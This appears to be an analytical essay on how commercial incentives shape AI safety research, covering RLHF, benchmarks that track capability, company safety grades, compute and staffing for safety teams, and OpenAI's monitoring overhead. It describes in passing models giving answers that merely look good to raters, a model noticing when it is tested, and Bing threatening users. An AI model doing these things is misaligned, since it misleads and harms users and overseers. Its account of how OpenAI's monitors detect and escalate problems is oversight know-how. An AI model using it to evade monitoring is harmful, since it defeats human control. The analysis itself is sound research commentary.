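Training on human feedback is the best-known case of safety research that turned out to sell. Developers usually train one model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the main model to produce answers that the first model scores highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, saw it as a basic step toward harder alignment problems. His team developed a version for language models that seemed ready for production, and some members began applying it to OpenAI's products. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with human feedback and released it in November 2022. It reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months.

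In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He argued that researchers need to build simple solutions before they can study how those solutions fail. People can judge a short answer fairly well, but they may be unable to judge a complex plan from a model that knows more than they do. One proposed remedy, having two models debate in front of a human judge, also relies on learning from costly human judgements. Researchers who refused to work on anything useful to a business would lack the practical experience to test such ideas.

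He also thought the commercial effect was small, because other people would have developed the method eventually and training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic put the effect much higher, crediting human feedback with most of ChatGPT's success. The critic estimated that the chatbot had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. Their disagreement narrowed when the critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano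 was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2% to 5%, and he estimated that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

They still disagreed about how much of this was due to human feedback. Comparing two OpenAI models provided a partial test, because OpenAI had trained only the newer one with the full method. Christiano thought the newer model was modestly better, but the two may also have differed in their training data. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users in early 2023, as evidence that a company could not build a saleable chatbot without human feedback, but that argument depended on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

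Another objection is that human feedback hides problems, since a model learns to give answers that look good to the people rating them. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without it, and that the method helps them create realistic failures to study. Critics also pointed out that if others would soon have developed the method anyway, as his defence assumed, his work did less good as well as little harm. He replied that doing research sooner and in a different way can still matter, but the same reasoning applies to the harm.

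Christiano did not think every improvement in human feedback counted as progress on alignment, but the method's commercial value does not show that it failed as safety research. It would be more worrying if companies funded only the safety research that improves today's chatbots. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favor such work, because methods such as debate need years of further research before they produce results.

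### When a safety score measures capability

Because safety and usefulness overlap, a company can present an ordinary improvement in its model as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for this practice and examines how easily safety benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score) allow it.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then combined them into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models. The capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the rankings were the same, and a negative correlation means that more capable models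 tended to do worse on the safety benchmark. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so researchers learn little from a safety benchmark with a similar figure that they would not learn from a capability test.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on supervising advanced models) | 88.8% |
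| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

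Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked capability. They advised safety researchers to concentrate on problems that greater capability alone will not solve, and to report how strongly each new benchmark correlates with capability.

A property that correlates highly can still be valuable, since people benefit from truthful models whatever the reason for the improvement. Its benchmark can also still be useful for some purposes. For example, researchers use the Brier score to check whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They can use it to compare two training methods fairly on one model, but across different chat models its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. Another measure of the same property had a correlation of only 20.1%.

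The study provides less evidence about motives. Ren and colleagues list public relations as one cause of safetywashing, along with researchers' pursuit of grants and a habit of labelling whatever safety teams produce as safety research. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators had included that part for comparison and scores on it closely tracked capability. The correlation cannot show whether the company meant to mislead anyone.

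Later studies of AI agents also found that the result depends on the metric. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and marks each one safe or unsafe. Models that scored higher on a broad exam of general knowledge also had higher average accuracy on the two kinds of record (a correlation of 0.71), but they were hardly more accurate on the safe records alone (0.16). On R-Judge's main metric, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 models.

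Agents that followed instructions better also tended to act more safely in *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks. But greater capability can make a model more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that GPT-5 may rank below GPT-2 on safety because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon. A company that wants a flattering safety score can therefore choose a measure on which stronger models do better.

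### Whether sales explain the pattern

Published papers are an incomplete record of what companies study. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their whole collection, yet companies run filters on their products every day. Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly for competitive reasons. A company may therefore know from its own logs how often users become dependent on its chatbot without publishing it. In that case the research exists, but the public has no access to it.

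Universities, which don't depend on chatbot sales, neglect many of the same topics. High-stakes uses are the subject of 6% of their papers, compared with 4% of the companies' papers. Commercial pressure may still reach universities indirectly. The companies' papers received about 120,000 citations, compared with 79,000 for more than twice as many university papers, so the companies' choice of topics probably influences what academics study. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that industry also draws universities toward its concerns through its money, computing resources and hiring.

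They also offer less commercial explanations, though they present the whole list as their own judgement. A researcher can spot an offensive sentence at once, but deskilling takes time to appear and is hard to measure. Academics who need to publish may also choose problems where they expect quick progress. This could help explain why interpretability is popular. Delaney and colleagues note that it suits academic publishing and doesn't require the largest models.

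Strauss and colleagues blame beliefs as well as money. They think concern about human extinction led researchers to look for danger inside the model rather than in how people use the product. That concern would lead to much of the same alignment and testing work as commercial incentives, so counting papers cannot separate the two causes.

Critics disagree about which research is missing. Strauss and colleagues want more work on harm from products in use. Silva and Oduro argue that a focus on catastrophe has pushed aside harm to Black communities, which none of the 2,182 safety papers they counted named. Delaney and colleagues worry more about neglected research on the dangers of future models. Silva and Oduro's count also gives some support to this concern, because only 28 of the safety papers dealt with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. But that number depends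 on how papers are classified. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* put 101 of its 2,328 papers in the same four categories.

Both complaints could be correct. In Silva and Oduro's count, 72% of safety papers concerned interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Alignment training and red-teaming help companies make AI systems reliable enough to sell. They may also help with more dangerous models later, but only if researchers go on to the harder problems that Christiano hoped to reach.

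## The view that commercial success supports safety

Some people in the industry think the overlap between safety work and saleable products helps safety. They argue that a careful company with strong sales can study the most capable models, pay for research and set standards that its rivals have to match. Amodei (2026), the best-known advocate of this view, calls the strategy a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom, and presents his strategy as a way to counteract it.

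### Why a careful company might need to lead

Some dangers appear only in the most capable models. For example, researchers who want to learn how to catch a model that recognises when it is being tested need such a model to study. A company that trains the strongest models sees these problems early and can try its safety methods on them. Its sales fund the necessary compute on a scale that donors could hardly match. Lawmakers also have reason to listen to a company that can tell them from experience what a safeguard costs. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, and had argued for a stronger version.

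Researchers can study a frontier model without building one. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. Such arrangements weaken the case for competing to build frontier models in order to study them, although the evaluators still need the company's permission.

Influence over rules can also serve the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists nine criticisms by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate. One concerns a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and another concerns the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled both better. He also argued that its sacrifices for safety over the past year far outweighed Calvin's list, citing examples such as its strict biological safeguards, its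 support for SB 53 and its delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz accepted that these sacrifices were large, but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to make them.

The comment about second place goes further than Amodei's own essay. In a footnote, he writes that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. He also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". The case for leading therefore depends on whether the extra influence is worth speeding up the field, and Amodei doesn't estimate either effect. In Gan's race model, a third company makes catastrophe much more likely, but the companies in the model are identical. A newcomer that was more careful than the others, or that persuaded them to take more care, would increase the risk less.

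### Zarkesh's criticism and Anthropic's response

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team and left in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 1 December 2026, he says he left partly because he no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

Zarkesh thinks his colleagues sincerely believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good. If it is, keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and compromises that protect its lead become easier to justify. But this reasoning works only while the rivals seem untrustworthy. Zarkesh worries that this gives Anthropic an incentive to think badly of them, because the better it thinks of OpenAI, the harder it is to defend its own acceleration. He says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then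 aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to want progress toward recursive self-improvement (models building better versions of themselves).

He believes that Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement. He says it has also helped Chinese developers, who use distillation, which is training models on the outputs of stronger ones.

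Zarkesh is more concerned about lost cooperation. In November OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well a model predicts text that companies normally keep private. He considers this a real offer to help set a shared pace, though he concedes that the measure is only a rough guide to danger and might favour OpenAI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), he complained that Amodei's essay gave the disclosure a single sentence. He added that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you hoped to influence.

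Fudenberg and Koh argue that, at intermediate levels of danger, companies hold back only when they expect their rivals to. If that is right, a company that wrongly distrusts a rival could help cause a race that neither wanted.

The letter is useful testimony about how Anthropic's staff reason, but weak evidence about how fast AI would have advanced without the company. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Anthropic had a public chatbot, so a race was likely even without Anthropic. Zarkesh also acknowledges that Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI has historical causes, and he gives the company much credit for its recent sacrifices, including moving many capabilities researchers to safety.

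Jacob Coxon, another employee who left recently, gave a different account of Anthropic's conduct. He resigned in September 2026 after four months, too early to keep any shares in the company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

Anthropic declined to comment on Zarkesh's letter, according to Business Insider, as cited in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026). Amodei's essay came out on 30 November, a day before the letter, so it is not a reply, but it contains the best evidence against the charge that Anthropic will not risk its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the company delayed pretraining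 (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up half of it. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, points out that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when new shareholders might have been expected to object. The delay illustrates how a lead is supposed to make more safety possible in the model of Armstrong and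 colleagues. One delay doesn't show how Anthropic would act if a rival were about to overtake it.

Other critics accept that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals but doubt that this is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the company draws others into two races, one toward good practice and one toward superintelligence. The harm outweighs the benefit if even the best current practice falls far short of what superintelligence would require. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard alignment is. If competent people can solve it with good engineering and moderate caution, having a careful company in front matters a great deal, but if it is much harder, the extra speed could do more harm than the company's example does good.

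In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely must also do everything possible to end the situation that made building it seem necessary. He doesn't claim to know whether it is right to build it for that reason.

### What customers will pay for

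A second argument for commercial success is that ordinary buyers want safe products. Businesses don't want an AI agent that deletes their files or invents figures, so a company that prevents such failures should sell more. In December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index to help buyers compare models on safety. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and whether the refusals hold up against common tricks. The index gives developers a reason to improve their refusals, but it doesn't reward them for finding a hidden goal in a model.

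Buyers reward a company for preventing harms that they would suffer themselves. Suppose a fault in a model will cause $10 million of damage, and each $1 million spent on fixing it halves the damage that remains. If the fault harms customers who can see the risk, they will pay less for the model, and the company bears the full loss through lower sales. Spending $3 million on the fix is then in its financial interest, and that leaves $1.25 million of damage. If the fault instead helps criminals defraud people who never bought the model, sales don't suffer. If courts make the company pay for 30% of that damage, it has a financial reason to spend only $1 million, which leaves $5 million of damage.

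| Spending on the fix | Damage prevented | Company's saving if customers are harmed | Company's saving if outsiders are harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $5 million | $5 million | $1.5 million |
| Second $1 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $0.75 million |
| Third $1 million | $1.25 million | $1.25 million | $0.375 million |
| Fourth $1 million | $0.625 million | $0.625 million | $0.1875 million |

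A profit-maximising company keeps spending on safety as long as each extra $1 million saves it more than $1 million. It spends $3 million to protect customers, leaving $1.25 million of damage, but only $1 million to protect outsiders, leaving $5 million. If courts made it pay for less than 20% of the damage to outsiders, it would spend nothing to protect them.

Liability narrows this gap, but it works poorly for catastrophes because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion, so its owners have a financial reason to spend at most a tenth of what prevention is worth to everyone. Amodei rejects the idea that liability alone can ensure safety, and in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he calls for regulation as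 well.

Companies sometimes spend more on protecting outsiders than this reasoning predicts. Anthropic's biological safeguards mainly protect people who are not its customers, and Amodei counts them among its commercially costly choices. If he is right about the cost, the safeguards come from the company's values or its fear of disaster, not from market pressure. Customer demand can also work against safety. Zarkesh gives the example of "zero data retention", an arrangement under which an AI company keeps no record of what a customer's staff ask or what the model answers. Business customers have good reasons to want this confidentiality, but it prevents the company from searching past exchanges for signs of misuse. Anthropic decided to end the arrangement, then reversed the decision, which Zarkesh regards as a safety policy giving way to competition.

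Anthropic's Claude app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company's dispute with the Pentagon, but this is weak evidence that consumers reward safety. Axios gave no download figures and covered only the first few days. The dispute brought Anthropic a lot of publicity, and some people may have downloaded the app out of curiosity. Downloading it is free, so the chart doesn't show how many people became paying customers. Those who approved of Anthropic's stand were rewarding a refusal to support surveillance and autonomous weapons, which is little indication of whether they would pay for better alignment research.

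### How practices spread between companies

Amodei's third argument is that good practice at one company influences the others. Rivals can adopt published safety methods, and competition for staff adds pressure. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of its importance. Amodei doesn't name the practices or companies involved, so outsiders can't check how often this happens.

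Safety frameworks are a more visible case. After Anthropic published one, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did too. This fits the idea of a Race to the Top, but governments were also applying pressure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, found that all five published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

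A company's example can also work together with law. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and a White House accord then recommended similar steps for the whole industry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the White House's SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Anthropic may have made the demand easier by showing that a company could operate under outside scrutiny, although the order of events doesn't prove that it did.

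Weaker practices also spread. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, in some cases making the pledge depend on what competitors did. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

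### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year to put reputational pressure on companies. For the July 2026 edition, seven independent experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The evidence runs up to 3 June. Each expert graded each area against a fixed standard, and the institute averaged the grades, counting A as 4, B as 3, C as 2, D as 1 and F as 0. The table includes two of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers companies' plans for keeping far more capable AI under control.

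| Company | July 2026 (score) | December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F |
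| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F |

If good practice were spreading quickly, the other companies should be catching up with Anthropic. Of the seven rivals graded in both editions, one improved, two kept the same grade and four fell. Seven months is a short time, though, and small changes may reflect the reviewers' judgement more than the companies' conduct. Ten of the index's 37 indicators also concern sharing information, so a company that did good work in secret would score badly.

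The three companies with the highest grades are also leaders in AI capability, which fits the claim that success supports safety. But money isn't enough. Meta's advertising business could pay for a very large safety team, yet the company earned only a D+, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Even the leaders scored lowest on existential safety, which customers have little reason to reward.

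### When only careful companies adopt a safeguard

Voluntary adoption of safety research could also backfire by helping careless companies take the lead. Suppose researchers invent a test that makes models safer but delays each new one. If only careful companies use it, careless companies move ahead. Better models then attract more investment and help build the next generation, so the gap can widen. If a careless company improved its models by 6% a month and a careful one by 5%, the careless company would be about 26% ahead after two years.

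This has not happened so far. Anthropic has the highest safety grade and also some of the strongest models. One reason may be that safety work often slows development only a little, or even improves the product, as human feedback did. Careful companies may also attract better staff, as Amodei argues. Zarkesh's account suggests a less comforting reason, that Anthropic requires a very strong case for any precaution that would risk its position. Methods that require little sacrifice can spread by example, but a method that causes months of delay puts its first adopters at a disadvantage unless their rivals adopt it too.

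## Have staff and compute for safety kept pace?

Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, 100 of them in safety research. Two years later it has 4,000 employees and 200 safety researchers. The number of safety researchers has doubled, but their share of the workforce has fallen from 10% to 5%.

Neither fact shows whether 200 people are enough. If the newest model takes three times as much work to check as the old one, the company needs 300 researchers working at the earlier pace and is 100 short. If AI tools have also doubled each researcher's output, the 200 do the work of 400, which is more than the company needs. Whether capacity meets need matters most for risk, but it is the hardest comparison to make because experts disagree about how much work a stronger model requires. Safety's share of resources is a better measure of a company's priorities than of risk.

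### The 20% promised to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. The company said it had no solution yet and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to that amount. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects between quarterly budget meetings, but executives routinely turned the team down. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew,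 Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI's promise was vague. One source said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100,000 chips and the company's total then doubled every year, it would have had 800,000 in the fourth year. On the most generous reading, the team would have had 20,000 chips in each year. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while the team's share of its chips fell from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth.

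In April 2026 Tech Brew cited a *New Yorker* report that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. Older chips do less work per hour, so if that share was measured in chips, it would overstate how much computing the team could do. The share would be consistent with the interpretation that most of the compute was due in the fourth year, but the team lasted less than a year.

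Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever's departure, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, according to Fortune (2024), and he said his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Five of Kahn's sources supported this account and said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, a falling-out among the company's leaders caused some of the shortage, and commercial pressure explains only the rest.

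After Leike left, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that the company had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They described relying more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation so that they would no longer work in isolation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to that argument but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

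OpenAI and Altman later said that the company was still keeping the 20% commitment, which they described as covering safety work across the company. But OpenAI had made the promise when it introduced the Superalignment team, and outsiders had understood the compute to be for that team. A company-wide total is also much harder to check, since OpenAI could count product safety toward it. The sources' accounts are consistent enough to make this the best-documented case of a frontier developer giving safety researchers less than they had been led to expect, but OpenAI has not published the compute records that would confirm or refute those accounts.

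### The Mission Alignment team

OpenAI created a separate Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. In early 2026 it disbanded the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company, as Platformer first reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist". Ropek (2026) writes in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that OpenAI confirmed the members had new roles, but the reports don't name the teams they joined.

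Accounts of what the team did conflict. Ropek's article described its focus as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Another version of the same article, quoted on the website Ftrain, described its purpose as communicating OpenAI's mission to the public and its own employees. Platformer reported that OpenAI set it up to promote the mission, which is closer to the second version. Such a team might have influenced how the company thought about safety, but ending it removed little or no alignment research. The name probably misled critics who list it with Superalignment as a second lost research team.

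### How many people work on safety

Reports of departures are easier to find than reports of hiring. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quoted a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left. Two years later, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cited an Axios report of further departures, including OpenAI's head of ethics and several senior alignment staff. These losses matter even if the company filled every post, because experienced people are hard to replace. But without hiring figures, the reports don't show that the safety staff shrank.

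The widest recent headcount comes from a March 2026 newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which gives "a rough estimate" of safety staffing at the leading companies. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. The summary lists about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

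Mentat points out that the count does not define a safety role, so it may include abuse investigators and policy staff as well as researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated the number of full-time technical safety staff at organisations around the world, and put OpenAI at 15 and Google DeepMind at 30. Most of the gap between 15 and 200 at OpenAI must come from different definitions of safety staff, since the company surely did not add that many safety researchers in about a year. Some must also come from undercounting, because an outsider working from research agendas and public teams will miss staff who work on safety part of the time.

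| Company | Figure | Who supplied it | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 safety staff, March 2026 | Olson, as summarised by Mentat | No, the counting method is not public |
| OpenAI | 15 technical safety staff, 2025 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Partly, by comparing it with public information about teams |
| Google DeepMind | 30 technical safety staff, 2025 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Partly, in the same way |
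| xAI | Two or three safety staff, March 2026 | Mentat, from earlier reports | No |
| Anthropic | About 6% of research compute, one week in July 2026 | Anthropic | Not yet |
| Meta | No comparable figure | | |

The 3.4% figure at least has a named author, who admits it is rough. Unsourced percentages on aggregator sites deserve no weight, because readers can't tell which jobs they include or which year they describe.

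Even a reliable headcount would soon be out of date. Evans (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, hiring across every function. If Olson's figure is right, about 4.4% of OpenAI's staff worked on safety in March. With 8,000 employees, OpenAI would need roughly 356 safety staff to keep that share, and the share would fall to 2.5% if it added no safety staff.

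Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that sales and related jobs rose over a year from 17% to 31% of advertised openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Both companies clearly gave selling a higher priority. The new sales jobs could have displaced openings in engineering, administration or safety, but the published shares don't show which.

### Compute, spending and papers

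Anthropic estimated that safety work took up about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research done by AI itself took up about 12%.

The 6% is a share of research compute, so safety's share of Anthropic's total compute must be smaller. If research used half of the company's chips and customers used the other half, safety would get 3% of the total. Gan assumed in his race model that safety gets about 9% of research compute, which is more than the share reported by Anthropic, the only developer to publish a comparable figure.

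One week of data is a poor basis for judging a trend, though. A large training run can use so many chips that safety's share falls even if safety researchers keep all of theirs. The figure may also be out of date, since Anthropic has moved many capabilities researchers to safety. Compute is also a bad measure of some kinds of safety research, because a team that studies the inside of a small model may need many people but few chips.

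Outsiders can't yet verify the number. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to have its embedded evaluators monitor such figures. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the post as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

One outside evaluation suggests that such access might give the public an evaluator's conclusions without most of the key evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other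 developers. An evaluator who checked the 6% under the same terms might be able to confirm the figure but not publish the evidence for it.

Spending figures are even scarcer. Epoch AI uses press reports to divide Anthropic's costs into research compute, other compute, and a remainder that includes staff. Safety costs fall under all three categories and are not listed separately.

Published papers cover more companies but measure resources poorly. Strauss and colleagues' 16% safety share combined five companies, including Meta but not xAI. Besides the rise at OpenAI and the fall at Anthropic, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a slight rise at Google DeepMind. The OpenAI trend rests on only 59 blog posts over ten years, so a handful of posts could change it. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies also overlapped or nearly did. The same analysis mentions that safety researchers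 at Google DeepMind seemed to have more trouble getting resources or permission to publish. This account is second-hand, but a count of finished papers would miss such a shortage.

### What OpenAI's 20% for monitoring pays for

In August 2026, while holding back some of its training, OpenAI published a 20% figure unrelated to the Superalignment promise. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though the share varies substantially by type of work. Inference means running a model to produce output, whether for a customer, a test or a training exercise.

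The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (word or word fragment) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If the model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the system pages staff, who are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

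OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as the model Sol uses tools. For Astra, a stronger model, the monitoring covers all inference with tools. The company told The Register that it would not pass the cost on to customers, but The Next Web notes that it did not say how much of its total compute it monitors. If a company used 100 units of compute, a 20% overhead on the monitored portion would add 6 units if it monitored 30 of them, but only 1 if it monitored 5.

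This money makes operation safer, like a factory's spending on guards and alarms, and the cost scales with the amount of work monitored. If OpenAI ran Astra half as often, it would spend about half as much on monitoring Astra, but its alignment researchers would have the same chips as before. Better research could even lower the cost. A team that invented an equally reliable monitor with a 5% overhead would have improved safety and cut spending on monitoring by three-quarters.

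Researchers can learn from what the monitors catch, so the two budgets are not entirely separate. The 20% also shows that OpenAI accepted a substantial cost that customers will not repay directly. A less prominent detail in the same announcement is more relevant to safety research. Many projects had to wait for OpenAI to move them to more secure computing environments, and it said it was moving safety and alignment work first. That gave safety researchers priority over other staff for a scarce resource, at least for those weeks. OpenAI also said it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research, but gave no amount.

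### Records that would settle the question

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could account for its compute. It would log every job with its owner, the type of chip, the time and the code or data involved, then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. This would show if a team had received its full quota in old hardware. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs, and the company would report the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not advancing capabilities. An outside auditor would check the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements carry legal liability, such as in financial disclosures.

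Dean and Larsen count research as capabilities work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. Under that rule, most research on human feedback would not count as safety. The rule makes it hard for a company to inflate its safety share by relabelling product development, but it would leave out some research that alignment researchers consider essential. A company could avoid arguments over classification by reporting work with both effects as a separate category. Dean and Larsen already count misuse filters separately from research, which would keep monitoring costs out of the research total.

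Accuracy is a harder problem. Dean and Larsen designed the system to verify a slowdown, in which capability research might fall from about two-thirds of a company's compute to a fifth. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, that error would hardly matter when measuring such a large drop, but it could exceed all the compute a company uses for safety research. Auditors would have to examine the safety projects individually, which is feasible if there are few.

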